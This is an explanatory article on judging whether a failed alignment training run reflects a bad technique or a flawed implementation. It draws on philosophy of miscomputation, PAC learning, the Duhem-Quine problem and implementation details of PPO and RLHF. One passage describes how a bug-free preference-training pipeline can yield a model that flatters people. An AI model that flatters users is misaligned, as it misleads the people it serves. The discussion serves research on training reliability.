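# Separating an alignment technique from its implementation

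## Design and implementation, in software and in model training

When a model trained to behave well behaves badly, its developers can say that the technique was right but its implementation in that run was flawed. A technique here is a training method described in general terms, together with the result it should produce, for instance "reward the model for honest answers, and it will answer honestly". The implementation is the code, settings, data and hardware used to carry out the technique, and a run is one training of one model from start to finish.

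When a training run produces a bad model, developers need to judge correctly whether the run or the technique was at fault. If the run was flawed, they should fix the flaw and train again. If the technique was wrong, they need a different one, because training again will produce another bad model at the same expense. A company that misjudges the cause may keep paying for runs of a method that cannot work, or abandon a good method because somebody loaded the wrong file.

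Software engineers routinely find that a good design was implemented badly, which makes the explanation sound plausible. They can tell because a program usually has a standard separate from its code that they can check the code against, but a trained model has such a standard only in part.

### Placing a fault in a program

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) traces a small program from its purpose down to the machine. The program computes factorials: the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. The specification states what a system must do, and people judge the system correct or faulty against it. Here the specification is "to obtain the factorial of an integer". The algorithm is a procedure for meeting the specification that is not yet written in any programming language: if the input is 0, return 1; otherwise multiply the input by the result of applying the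 same procedure to the input minus 1. A programmer then writes the algorithm as code, in this case a few lines of C. Finally, a physical machine with enough memory executes the code.

Any step can go wrong, and the remedy depends on which one did. Floridi and colleagues consider an algorithm that adds where it should multiply. Given 4, it would return 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1, or 11, and careful coding would not help because the procedure itself is wrong. Alternatively, the algorithm may be right but the code wrong. If the programmer stores the result in a variable type that cannot exceed 32,767, the program works up to 7, whose factorial is 5,040, but fails at 8, whose factorial is 40,320. Even if the algorithm and code are both correct, the machine may run out of memory before it finishes. The specification can also be wrong, and strictly speaking this one is, because it allows any integer and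 negative integers have no factorial. Given −1, the procedure moves on to −2 and −3 and never reaches 0. The repair should start with the specification, which should have said "non-negative integer".

The philosopher Giuseppe Primiero gives a fuller list of levels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces in *The Philosophy of Computer Science*: intention, specification, algorithm, code, machine code, execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the levels below it. An engineer can therefore locate a fault by starting at the top and looking for the first level that does not do what the level above it requires. The lower levels inherit the fault, however well built they are. The top level, intention, is what the customer wanted, and an engineer can check the specification against it only by finding out what people had in mind.

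Why should the specification have this authority over the program? Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, answers that people confer it. In a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The definition is a piece of mathematics and nothing more until somebody decides that it governs a certain program P. From then on P is correct if, for all numbers x, y and z,

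P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z).

The condition is that whenever the program turns x and y into z, z is their greatest common divisor. If the condition fails, the programmers keep the definition and change the program, whereas someone who only had a hypothesis about the program would change the hypothesis.

A mathematician can prove that condition for the program as an abstract object, but only experiment can show whether it holds for a program running on a real machine. Turner points out that running the program also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. A wrong output therefore shows that something failed to meet the specification, but not which part. The same difficulty arises in model training.

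Turner concedes that this picture is idealised, since people also revise specifications, for example when a system would cost too much or when the text turns out not to express what the client meant. Petricek (2015) observes in *Miscomputation in Software Development* that large software systems rarely have a full specification, though they have many errors. Even so, somebody wrote the code for a purpose, and a reviewer can read it with that purpose in mind.

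Alan Turing had drawn a coarser distinction in 1950, between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine works as designed but its output is false. One of Turing's examples was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from observed cases, a method he expected to give wrong results occasionally. This example fits today's language models better than it fitted the computers of 1950.

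Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, expanded the distinction into a taxonomy with four main categories. Mistakes are conceptual errors, such as contradictory requirements or a designer's misreading of the customer's request. Failures occur when one level does not deliver what the level above requires, as when the factorial algorithm adds instead of multiplying. Slips are violations of the programming language's rules, such as a missing bracket or a variable used before it has a value; modern programming tools catch most of them. Operational malfunctions are hardware breakdowns, which correspond to Turing's errors of functioning.

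Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that these are not errors in computing. On this view, there are only hardware problems and design errors, and the machine computes wrongly in neither case. A computer with a bad program still runs that program correctly. A logic gate that has drifted from computing AND to computing OR still responds exactly as its changed physical structure dictates. Even readers who don't fully accept this argument can take from it that a machine is flawed only relative to a standard people hold it to. Anyone who calls a training run flawed therefore needs to say what standard they are comparing it with.

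### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the parameters in stages.

In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. More exactly, it lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the whole text. This sum is called a loss, the term for any quantity that training tries to lower. Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

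Post-training is everything that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which makes the same kind of adjustment as pretraining, but on conversations that show the answers they want. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), pretraining builds general capabilities, and fine-tuning adapts them to particular tasks such as following instructions.

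Examples can show a good answer, but they do not rank one passable answer above another. For that, people (or another AI model) compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with. In mathematics and programming an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does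 without one altogether and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

Actual pipelines are longer, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) calls them increasingly elaborate. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model trained on AMD chips, lists six stages: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The less familiar stages can affect performance. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave one copy of a model 500 billion tokens of mid-training, much of it about software engineering, then fine-tuned that copy and an unmodified one in the same way. The first copy scored 3.8, 7.0 and 3.5 points higher on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and the fine-tuning alone cannot explain the difference.

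At every stage, people also make choices that a general description of the technique leaves open. Hyperparameters are settings people choose before training, unlike parameters, which the model learns from data. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, the batch size sets how many examples the program processes per adjustment, and the number of epochs sets how many times it goes through the data. For one fine-tuning comparison, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* gives 3 epochs, a batch size of 256, a maximum length of 8,192 tokens and a learning rate of 0.000001.

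Arcee chose different settings for its model Trinity Large. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company raised the learning rate gradually to a tenth of its pretraining peak, lowered it linearly to zero, and cut off every example at about 64,000 tokens. This seemingly minor cutoff would remove the important part of a long conversation if that part came at the end. Arcee used most of its computing time for pretraining, so it kept post-training light, and it calls the resulting model preliminary.

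A training run also depends on its data mixture and its seed. The data mixture determines which sources of data go into a stage and in what proportions. The seed is a number that fixes the run's pseudo-random choices, including the initial weights, the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, which of many possible answers the model writes. Together, the code, settings, data, starting model and seed form the recipe, the full list of choices someone would need to start the run again. Outsiders rarely get a full recipe. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* points out that technical reports seldom explain how developers build, filter and weight their mid-training data. The Instella-MoE team, by contrast, released training code, settings, data mixtures and intermediate versions of the model.

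### Where the analogy breaks

People write the training code but not the trained behaviour, and Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) base their account of errors in machine learning on this distinction in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*. They divide a learning system into the training sample (the data), the training engine (the program that does the training, with its hyperparameters) and the learned model that results. The engine is ordinary software, and the ladder from specification to execution applies to it as it does to the factorial program. They argue that the learned model has no functional specification of its own; its behaviour emerges when the engine runs on the sample.

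Some faults in such a system are familiar. Buda and colleagues give the example of a developer who pairs two incompatible components. Binary cross-entropy, a common loss for yes-or-no questions, includes the term log(1 − p), where p should be a probability between 0 and 1. If the network's last layer can output any positive number, p may be 3, and the logarithm of −2 is not a real number. In another of their examples, a developer forgets to set the batch size, and the program uses an unsuitable default. They class both as design errors. A competent reviewer could find either by reading the code.

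Other failures involve no bug in the code. Buda and colleagues recall a classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. Wolves in the training photographs often stood in snow, and the model learned to go by the background. The training program worked correctly, because it was designed to find whatever features separated the two sets of pictures, and snow did. The photographs were a poor choice only if the aim was to recognise the animals themselves, and that aim appeared nowhere in the program. The same thing can happen with a reward model. If the people who compare answers tend to favour those that agree with them, a program with no bugs will train a reward model that reproduces this preference, and reinforcement learning, also working correctly, will use it to produce a model that flatters people.

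A wrong answer is also weaker evidence of a fault in a learned model than in ordinary software. If the factorial program returns 11 for the input 4, there is a fault somewhere on the ladder. A learned model only approximates its target from a limited set of examples, and the target usually contains noise that no model could predict, so Buda and colleagues regard some prediction errors as inevitable. A single bad output therefore doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, which was already true of Turing's induction machine.

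Developers do, however, write down how a trained model should behave, and on Turner's account that text is a specification if they hold the model to it. But nobody derives an algorithm from the sentence "decline to help build weapons", or code from that algorithm, so there is no level between the sentence and the parameters that a reviewer could read and compare with the level above it. Training replaces the derivation, and it uses examples and scores as proxies for the sentence.

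The developers therefore judge the run by the technique's description of the method, and the model's behaviour by the result the technique promised. In the factorial program, a bad result means that some level did not correctly implement the one above it. In model training, a run can follow the method exactly and still produce bad behaviour, and then the developers must look for the cause in chance or in the technique itself. To blame the run, they need to find a point where it departed from the stated technique and have reason to think that the departure caused the failure.

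## Stating the technique so that it can be right or wrong

Developers have to write down a technique and the result they expect from it before they can ask whether a run departed from the technique. Suppose a company wants its language model to make fewer false statements. Its developers collect 50,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, and people who have looked up the facts mark the more accurate answer in each pair. The developers train a reward model on these comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning. They expect this preference training to reduce the share of the model's answers that contain a false statement to below 2%.

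After the run, the model answers 2,000 new test questions, and 180 of the answers (9%) contain a false statement. The choice of questions can't explain this result, because a model with a true rate of 2% would give about 40 such answers and rarely more than 55. The developers say that the technique is sound and this run was flawed. Whether they could be right depends on exactly what they had claimed.

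### Four forms of the claim

"Preference training brings the rate below 2%" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each.

| Form of the claim | In the invented example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some setting works | At least one choice of hyperparameters gets the rate below 2% | Failure at every possible setting, or a proof that none can succeed |
| The stated settings work | A learning rate of 0.000001, with the other settings on the developers' list, gets the rate below 2% | Failure at exactly those settings |
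| Every setting in a stated range works | Any learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000002 gets the rate below 2% | Failure at any one setting in the range |
| Runs succeed with probability at least 1 − δ | With δ = 0.1, at least nine runs in ten get the rate below 2% in the long run | Enough runs to show that failures are more common than δ |

Researchers can almost never refute the claim that some setting works, because there are too many settings to try. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts 16 hyperparameters in DQN, an algorithm from 2015, and 25 in its successor Rainbow. With only three values for each hyperparameter, DQN has about 43 million combinations and Rainbow about 850 billion.

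The claim that some setting of a technique works can be true and still mean very little. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, imagine an algorithm whose hyperparameters include every parameter of the policy, the learned rule for choosing actions. Tuning it until it worked would find a good policy by trial and error, so the algorithm would look optimal without having learned anything. Similarly, if a language model's weights counted as settings, the claim would mean only that a truthful model can exist.

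Ordinary tuning has a milder version of this problem. Researchers often search for the best hyperparameters and then report how that setting performs over several seeds. Jordan and colleagues object that such a report leaves out the effort and luck that went into the search. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes experiments in which searches set up slightly differently would support contradictory conclusions about which algorithm is better.

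A claim about stated settings is much easier to test, and the settings may be the most important part of the technique. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameters than on its mathematical properties. Developers who publish only the mathematics may therefore leave out whatever made the method work. A claim about a range of settings is stronger and more useful to other developers, who seldom reproduce every setting exactly. One failure inside the range refutes it, but no number of successes can prove it, because a setting such as the learning rate always has untested values between the tested ones.

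Seeds complicate both of these claims. Read strictly, "the stated settings work" means that they work with every seed, so one unlucky run would refute it. Few developers mean anything so strict, and they should then give a probability. If X is the rate of false statements at the end of a run, the claim becomes

Pr(X < 2%) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the share of failed runs that the developers accept. One run at 9% is compatible with δ = 0.1, although ten in a row would hardly be.

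The developers also need to say what varies from run to run, whether the seed alone or the settings as well. Jordan and colleagues call an algorithm complete if its user has to supply only basic facts about the task, such as the number of possible actions. A complete algorithm includes a way of choosing its own hyperparameters, even if it just draws them at random from a stated distribution, and a bad draw counts against the algorithm. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes a similar view of algorithms meant for deployment, treating any search for settings as part of the algorithm and counting it toward the resources the algorithm uses. Few algorithms meet this standard. In supervised learning, developers can hold back some data and keep the settings that predict it best, but reinforcement learning has no general procedure of this kind.

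### A guarantee with explicit conditions

Theorists have worked out some claims of the 1 − δ form completely. The best known come from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In a simple case, a learner chooses one rule from a finite list H. The theorem for this case assumes that some rule on the list is always right, that the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases, and that the learner chooses a rule that agrees with every example.

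Suppose a bad rule is one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. It agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Since the list contains at most |H| bad rules, the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no greater than δ if

n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

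The learner is then probably approximately correct, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most ε. For a list of 1,000 rules, an ε of 2% and a δ of 5%, 496 examples are enough.

If learners with 496 examples exceeded the 2% limit in far more than 5% of runs, one of the theorem's conditions must have been false, and nobody would need to doubt the theorem itself. An investigator could check, for instance, whether the examples were independent and whether the program returned a rule that agreed with all of them. In such a case, "the technique is right and the implementation was wrong" has a clear meaning.

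Developers who align large models have no comparable theorem, because they can't meet its conditions. Users ask different questions from those in the training data, and their questions change over time. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the answers it learns from, so the examples shift as the model changes. Nobody knows whether any choice of weights would make the model always right, and the people who judge its answers make mistakes.

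The number of examples required is also discouraging. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each is one of 2^(112 billion) possible models, so with the same ε and δ the formula requires nearly 4 trillion labelled examples. Subtler measures of the size of a class of models give smaller numbers, but the results still depend on future questions resembling the training data. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) argues more generally that every estimate of error rests on assumptions that evidence cannot fully justify.

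A narrower guarantee is possible. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harmfulness, and they set aside some prompts for a final test. Their program trains a candidate model to earn high rewards while keeping its estimated cost, plus a safety margin, under a limit. It then runs the candidate on the m prompts set aside and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

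U = mean cost + t × s / √m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a number from Student's t distribution that grows as δ shrinks. If U is zero or less, the program returns the model; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a model whose true average cost is above zero is at most δ. Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

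This guarantee also requires that the test prompts be independent draws from the same distribution as later prompts, that there be enough of them for the t distribution to be a good approximation, and that the cost model measure what people mean by harm. The protection comes from the final test, so it would hold however the developers had trained the candidate. Even a program that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee limits the risk of releasing a bad model, but the developers in the example had claimed that their training would produce a good one.

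### Specification or hypothesis

Turner's contrast suggests a way to decide what kind of standard an alignment technique is when there is no theorem. When a program fails its specification, people change the program, but when a hypothesis fails its test, they change the hypothesis. The wording of a text alone doesn't settle whether it is a specification or a hypothesis because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a specification and a description of a system can contain exactly the same information.

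An alignment technique includes both a specification and a hypothesis. The specification is the description of the method. If it gives a learning rate of 0.000001 and somebody typed 0.00001, the run was wrong and the description can stay as it is. The hypothesis is that runs following the description will end below 2%. If such runs keep ending at 9%, the hypothesis is false, and the developers should change it or give it up.

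The two are easy to confuse because the 2% figure is also a requirement on the finished model. A model at 9% fails that requirement, and the company shouldn't release it. But no number of failing models can refute a requirement. Developers who defend the technique by saying that the model missed its target have defended only the target, when the dispute was about whether the technique reaches it.

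Nobody can settle that dispute by reading the method's description. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that even a full account of the training data, the loss and the network's architecture does not fully specify the resulting model. Finding out what the method produces therefore requires experiments.

### The Duhem-Quine problem

The difficulty is that nobody can test a hypothesis alone. To predict a rate below 2%, the developers have to assume that preference training works as claimed (call this T), and also that the comparison files are correct, that the code computes the right loss, that the base model is suitable and that the people who graded the test answers knew the facts. If the auxiliary assumptions are A₁ to Aₙ, the prediction has the form

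(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → rate below 2%.

A rate of 9% shows that at least one of the statements in the brackets is false. Logic alone cannot determine which one.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts one of his examples. Newton's followers predicted from his particle theory that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault's experiment indicated that it travels more slowly. Duhem replied that the result counted against everything they had used to derive the prediction, including their assumptions about how water acts on the particles. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

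Scientists who blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption are sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but Vulcan does not exist and the theory was at fault. The two explanations looked alike at the time, and a similar excuse for a training run is hard to judge for the same reason.

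The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. He argued that people could keep any belief if they changed enough of their other beliefs, in extreme cases even their logic. Larry Laudan replied in 1990 that this shows only what people could do, and that much of it would be unreasonable. Quine's defenders answer that standards of reasonableness are also beliefs that people can revise. That answer may matter for a general theory of knowledge, but a company and its critics already agree on logic, arithmetic and most of what makes a good experiment. They only have to choose among a few dozen assumptions about one run, and philosophers have made some practical suggestions for doing that.

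Imre Lakatos proposed judging repeated rescues of a theory by what they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that, in his view, scientists protect a hard core of central claims by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it, and may reasonably do so for a long time. Copernicus's theory implied a small yearly shift in the positions of stars, which astronomers failed to see for nearly three centuries before detecting it in 1838. But the adjustments should predict something new, and some of the predictions should come true. For instance, a developer who blames a technique's failure on a faulty file of comparisons about medical questions should expect false statements to be concentrated in medical answers, which others can check. If the adjustments only explain away each failure after it happens, the research programme is degenerating.

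Other philosophers divide the blame by means of probability. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let p be the probability, before the failure, that the technique works, and let q be the probability that the run was carried out properly if it does. After the failure, the probability that the technique works is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The formula assumes that the failure rules out only the combination of a working technique and a proper run, so it ignores unlucky seeds. Suppose the developers are initially 90% confident in the technique. If they have hardly checked the run and put q at 60%, the failure lowers their confidence only to 78%. If careful checks have raised q to 95%, the same failure lowers it to 31%. It can therefore be rational to suspect the run when a technique has a good record, and a failed run that nobody has checked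 is weak evidence about the technique.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the probabilities. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, discusses a well-known calculation by Jon Dorling about the Moon, whose motion disagreed with a prediction from Newtonian theory. Dorling assigned a probability of 0.9 to the theory and 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability was still 0.897, while the assumption's had fallen to 0.003. Mayo points out that anyone who swapped the starting numbers would reach the opposite verdict by the same calculation. A company that believes in its technique and a critic who doesn't could therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree.

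Mayo proposes instead to test the auxiliary assumption separately. During the eclipse of 1919, astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight, and one set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to favour Einstein, which made opponents more suspicious, but an analysis of the data justified his explanation by showing that the mirror was at fault. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) finds the same practice in the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists had tested each auxiliary assumption under several conditions.

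This approach suits model training because people generally understand the code and the data files better than they understand what training will do. It also lets developers leave the verdict open. Mayo distinguishes having positive grounds to blame an auxiliary assumption from being unable to rule it out. If the developers in the example say only that something may have gone wrong with the run, they have no positive grounds and have shown at most that the technique might still work.

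### Three conditions for blaming the run

The following conditions are this reference's own synthesis of these replies and of ordinary experimental practice. The diagnosis "the technique was right, but this run was flawed" is well defined if:

1. the developers stated the technique before the failure;
2. an investigator can identify the departure without looking at the outcome; and
3. correcting only the departure removes the failure in repeated runs.

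Suppose an investigator in the invented example finds that one of the ten comparison files has its columns reversed. For 5,000 of the 50,000 pairs, the reward model learned to prefer the less accurate answer. The written technique required the opposite, so this is a departure from it. The investigator could establish this by comparing the file with the raters' original records, even if the model had ended at 1%. The developers then restore the columns, change nothing else and train several times with different seeds. They also need to repeat the faulty version, in case the 9% came from an unlucky seed. If the corrected runs end below 2% and the faulty ones don't, the developers have good reason to think the reversed file caused the problem.

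*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, similarly recommends changing exactly one thing at a time in experiments, since otherwise nobody can tell which change helped. It also describes the opposite of rescuing a bad technique, which is blaming a technique for a flaw in its implementation. When a program ran out of memory, an agent concluded that the method "doesn't scale", but the cause was a large matrix that the program did not need to build. With that part replaced, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

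Under these conditions, developers can't always save a failed technique by blaming the run. They might say that the learning rate was too high, although the run used the one on their list. They are then proposing a new technique, which they are free to state and test, but the old claim about the stated settings has still failed. They might say that the comparisons must have been poor because the model would otherwise have learned to be accurate, but then their only evidence for the departure is the failure it should explain. Or they might find a real departure, such as a missing batch of data, correct it and get 8%, which shows that the departure did not cause most of the failure.

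A developer could still keep looking for differences between the run and its description. Any large run probably has dozens of small ones, and a developer who corrects them one at a time, with a single new run for each, may eventually get a good result by luck. Repeated runs and a record of every correction tried make that less likely. The conditions can't force anyone to stop searching, but they put the burden of proof on the person who blames the run.

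The conditions are also only as useful as the claim is precise. If the developers claimed only that some setting works, no choice of settings can be a departure, because they never ruled any out. If they stated a range, any setting outside it is a departure. If they claimed that the technique works with some probability, a run can fail without any departure, because the claim allows a share δ of runs to fail.

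One objection is that the third condition is too strict, because two departures might each be enough to cause the failure, such as a reversed file and a bug that switches off the reward model's updates. Correcting either one alone would leave the rate at 9%, even though both were real faults. The investigator should then correct them together and treat the pair as the departure, provided that each passes the second condition separately. Without that requirement, developers could add a convenient settings change to a genuine bug fix and credit the improvement to the fix.

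## Deciding which details belong to the technique

A run can depart from a technique only in details the technique specifies, so developers have to decide which details to include. Published descriptions usually centre on one idea, such as a new loss function, and leave the rest to an appendix or the code. Readers then treat the central idea as the technique and everything else as implementation. Researchers who have tested this division have often found that much of the result came from the details treated as implementation.

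### PPO and its nine additions

The best-known case concerns two reinforcement learning algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) and its successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017). Both improve a policy in small steps, because the data come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. TRPO solves the problem

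maximise E[ρA], subject to KL ≤ δ,

where E is the average over the recorded actions and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies differ. Enforcing the limit takes a lot of computation, so PPO drops it and changes the objective instead:

maximise E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)].

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more likely brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.

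PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and researchers widely credited its clipped objective. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the TRPO code lacked and the PPO paper barely described or left out. The code limits how far the value network, which predicts future reward, can move in one update. It divides rewards by a running standard deviation, starts from orthogonal weight matrices with a different scale for each layer, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. It also clips rewards, normalises and clips observations, uses the hyperbolic tangent as its activation function, and caps the overall size of each gradient.

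Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test the first four fully. They trained simulated robots with all 16 combinations of the four, using five seeds at each of several learning rates, and kept the best learning rate for each combination. Without that tuning, a combination could have looked bad only because the learning rate didn't suit it. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward.

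They then separated the algorithm from the additions. PPO-M is PPO without the additions, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. The table gives average rewards on three robots, and each average covers at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| Effect of the algorithm (AAI) | 242 | 99 | 224 |
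| Effect of the additions (ACLI) | 557 | 421 | 444 |

The last two rows use these definitions:

AAI = max(|PPO − TRPO+|, |PPO-M − TRPO|)

ACLI = max(|PPO − PPO-M|, |TRPO+ − TRPO|)

The names stand for "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement", although each measure takes the larger of two differences rather than their average. The additions had the larger effect on all three robots. Without them, PPO kept a clear lead over TRPO only on Humanoid. When both algorithms had them, TRPO scored 224 higher than PPO on Humanoid. That comparison was not quite even, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best additions for TRPO+ and gave it an extra one, while PPO kept its standard set.

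They also removed the clipping by setting ε to 10³², and again searched for the best additions. This version beat PPO-M on all three robots. It roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid but scored well below it on Walker2d (2867 against 3292), so the clipping may still help.

The clipping matters so little partly because it has no effect on the first step of each update, when the new policy is still identical to the old one and ρ is 1 for every action. A large first step can move ρ far outside the clipping range, and the clipped objective may then have no gradient to bring it back. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the optimizer, including its learning rate. In the experiments, ρ regularly exceeded the limit that PPO is supposed to approximate.

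Suppose a developer in 2018 had implemented PPO from the paper's central formula and got poor results. The implementation would have matched the formula but lacked nine features of the official code. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces several rewrites of the official code that could give different results from the original paper, so anyone who claims to reproduce PPO has to name a version.

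### Details in language-model training

Engstrom and colleagues distinguished their nine additions from "implementation choices", such as whether to use PyTorch or TensorFlow, two libraries for training neural networks. But a team that rebuilt OpenAI's early TensorFlow code for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in PyTorch found that even this choice could matter.

The difference lay in Adam, the most common optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. At step t it corrects both for having started at zero, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), and updates the parameter θ by

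θ ← θ − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero (unrelated to PPO's clipping range). The Adam paper also gives a rearranged formula that adds ε to √v instead of √v̂. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) explains that PyTorch uses the first formula and TensorFlow the rearranged one. With the same ε and the usual β₂ of 0.999, PyTorch's constant is effectively about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's at the first step, so its early updates can be much larger.

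The team replayed OpenAI's recorded prompts, answers and rewards through both versions. After two epochs, the policy had moved about six times as far with PyTorch's Adam, measured by approximate KL divergence, and the program had clipped ρ 4.4 times as often. When the team wrote a TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch, changing only the optimizer's formula, the figures returned almost to OpenAI's. Still, it is hard to call PyTorch's version a departure, because "Adam with ε = 0.00001" describes both. The effect also depended on model size. GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version, but the larger GPT-2 XL's updates were visibly more aggressive with PyTorch's, so a developer who tested only the smaller model would have judged the detail harmless.

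*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 details from a reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. Some of them preserve the meaning of the formulas. For example, Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model would give the same word different probabilities on two passes, so PPO's ρ would differ from 1 before the policy had changed.

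Another detail, which does not appear in the equations of RLHF, is how the program handles the end of a summary. Programs pad short examples to equal length with a filler token and leave the filler out of the loss. Many developers use the end-of-text token as filler, so the loss also omits the real end-of-text tokens and the model may never learn to stop. The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end-of-text token, so a summary without one has no valid score, and Huang and colleagues give it −1.

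A paper and its code can also disagree. OpenAI's paper gives the spread of the reward model's initial output weights as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the model, but the code uses 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues regard the paper's version as a typo. The two values would agree if the paper meant a variance and the code a standard deviation, but someone reading only the paper could not be sure which to use.

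A complete list of details makes a method repeatable but doesn't guarantee that it works. With all these details in place, an AI judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones almost 80% of the time. But two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model won fewer than 20% of comparisons, partly because they ran words together without spaces, even though they earned higher rewards than the other runs of that size.

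### DPO against PPO

By early 2024, DPO was beating PPO on many academic benchmarks, although PPO had produced some of the most successful commercial models. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that researchers had been using PPO badly. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs, adding three details to a baseline version of PPO one after another. They measured the share of introductory problems the model solved within five attempts.

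| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Baseline PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

The drift penalty compares the trained model with the reference model. A developer who had stopped at the baseline would have concluded that PPO makes models worse at programming, but with all three details PPO clearly improved on fine-tuning.

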